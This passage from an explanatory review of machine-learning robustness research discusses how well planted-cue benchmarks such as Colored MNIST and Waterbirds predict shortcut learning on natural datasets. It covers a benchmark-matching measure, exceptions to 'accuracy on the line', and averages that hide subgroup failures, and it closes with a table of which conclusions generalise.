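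*K* = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model)].

A high *K* means that reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious cue is probably a major source of difficulty. Unlike cue strength, *K* also depends on how easily the model learns the cue and the task. On versions of Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation raised *K*, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

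The table shows five of the benchmarks. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher number in the last column means that agreement with other benchmarks falls more steeply as the difference in *K* grows, in line with the third requirement.

| Benchmark | Cue | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Third requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Planted, images | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
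| Waterbirds | Planted, images | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Natural, images | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | Natural, text | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | Natural, text | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Both planted benchmarks do well, so a planted cue doesn't make a benchmark invalid by these criteria. MultiNLI, a natural benchmark, fails the third requirement. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, which suggests that spurious cues are not its main difficulty. Its disagreement with Waterbirds may therefore be due more to NICO++ itself than to planted cues.

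The results for text are less reliable. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and a different kind of model for images, and they point out that *K* values from different models aren't comparable. But CivilComments and MultiNLI were the only text benchmarks, so their scores on the third requirement must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks.

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K* for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. They compared this with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. Their approach gave the highest worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but most of the gains were around a point or less, and there was one large loss. Its average over the eight datasets was 71.8%, slightly below the 72.3% from choosing by the average over valid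 benchmarks.

In two of these tests, Bell and colleagues used a benchmark with a planted cue to choose a method for a natural dataset. For CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the closest benchmark was a variant of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds. The chosen method scored 74.0%, about the same as the 74.2% from choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. For MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the closest benchmark was Colored MNIST. The method chosen this way scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% from choosing by the average. Two cases are too few for a general rule, and both involve images. Bell and colleagues could not test the approach on text because they had no suitable second benchmark.

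### Natural test sets may not expose the shortcut

Researchers often test robustness on natural benchmarks by comparing a model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on data from other sources. Across many models, the two accuracies tend to rise together, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers have taken this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should lose that accuracy on data where the shortcut fails.

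The pattern has exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) reports that on several natural datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. It argues that earlier studies missed such cases because their methods were flawed.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the usual test sets are at fault. They mathematically derive conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they probably do not test what researchers use them to test.

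Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can learn to rely on the tube. If X-rays from a second hospital also show tubes in most patients with collapsed lungs, the model will do well there too, so the test will not reveal the problem.

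A reversed test set with a planted cue avoids this, because the experimenter ensures that the cue misleads. In all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' comparisons of IRM with standard training, the method that did better on matched text did worse on reversed text, which is the opposite of the "accuracy on the line" pattern. But the experimenter chooses the change in the data, which may never happen in practice.

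An average score can also hide the problem, even when a natural test set contains the examples that would reveal it. Suppose model A scores 90% on one half of an unfamiliar test set and 60% on the other, while model B scores 70% on both. A has the higher average, 75% to 70%, but scores ten points lower than B on the second half. If A also does better on familiar data, the average makes A look more robust.

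Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in six image collections and CivilComments. For CivilComments, they trained 710 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and recorded which test comments each one labelled correctly. They then looked for a large group of comments on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, and checked it on models they had not used in the search. The group they found contained 25,000 of the 52,823 comments, and the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the group was −0.3 or lower. For random groups of comments, the correlation was strongly positive.

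A correlation of −0.3 is fairly weak, and shortcuts are not the only possible cause. If a comment has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to predict the right one and be marked wrong. Wrong labels alone probably can't explain the result for a group of 25,000, but models also differ in how readily they flag comments. As in the comparison of generative classifiers, this can change their accuracy on toxic comments without changing how much they rely on identity terms. Salaudeen and colleagues also weakened their claim between versions of the abstract, first writing that the positive pattern is often an artefact of averaging and then, in the published version, that it can be.

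### Which conclusions carry over

A natural dataset is useful for checking a planted-cue result only if standard training fails on it and the test data include enough examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. It should also resemble the planted version in cue strength, prevalence and availability. If a method works on one and fails on the other, the experimenter can change these properties one at a time in the planted version to look for the reason.

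The table applies the evidence above to common conclusions from planted-cue tests, assuming that the experimenter has used the controls described earlier.

| Conclusion | Is a planted-cue test enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This model relied on this cue | Yes | The same sentences with different cues isolate the effect |
| High ordinary accuracy can hide a shortcut | Yes | One clear case is enough |
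| This training method does not always prevent shortcut learning | Yes | One clear failure is enough |
| Making this cue more common increases reliance on it | Yes, for the models and cues tested | The experimenter can keep everything else the same, but the size of the effect may differ elsewhere |
| This method will work on a particular real dataset | No, it needs a similar natural dataset too | Real cues can be rarer, overlap or carry meaning |
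| One model is more robust than another | No, it needs several natural datasets too | The order can change with the cue |
| This tool can find unknown shortcuts | No, it needs natural cases with a confirmed cause too | A planted token is easier to recognise than a style |
| Accuracy will fall by the same amount in practice | No, the inference fails | The experimenter chose the cue strength and how often the cue misleads |
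| A model that ignores the planted cue has no shortcuts | No, the inference fails | It may rely on other features |
| Shortcuts like this are common in real datasets | No, the inference fails | Planting a cue gives no information about how often it occurs naturally |
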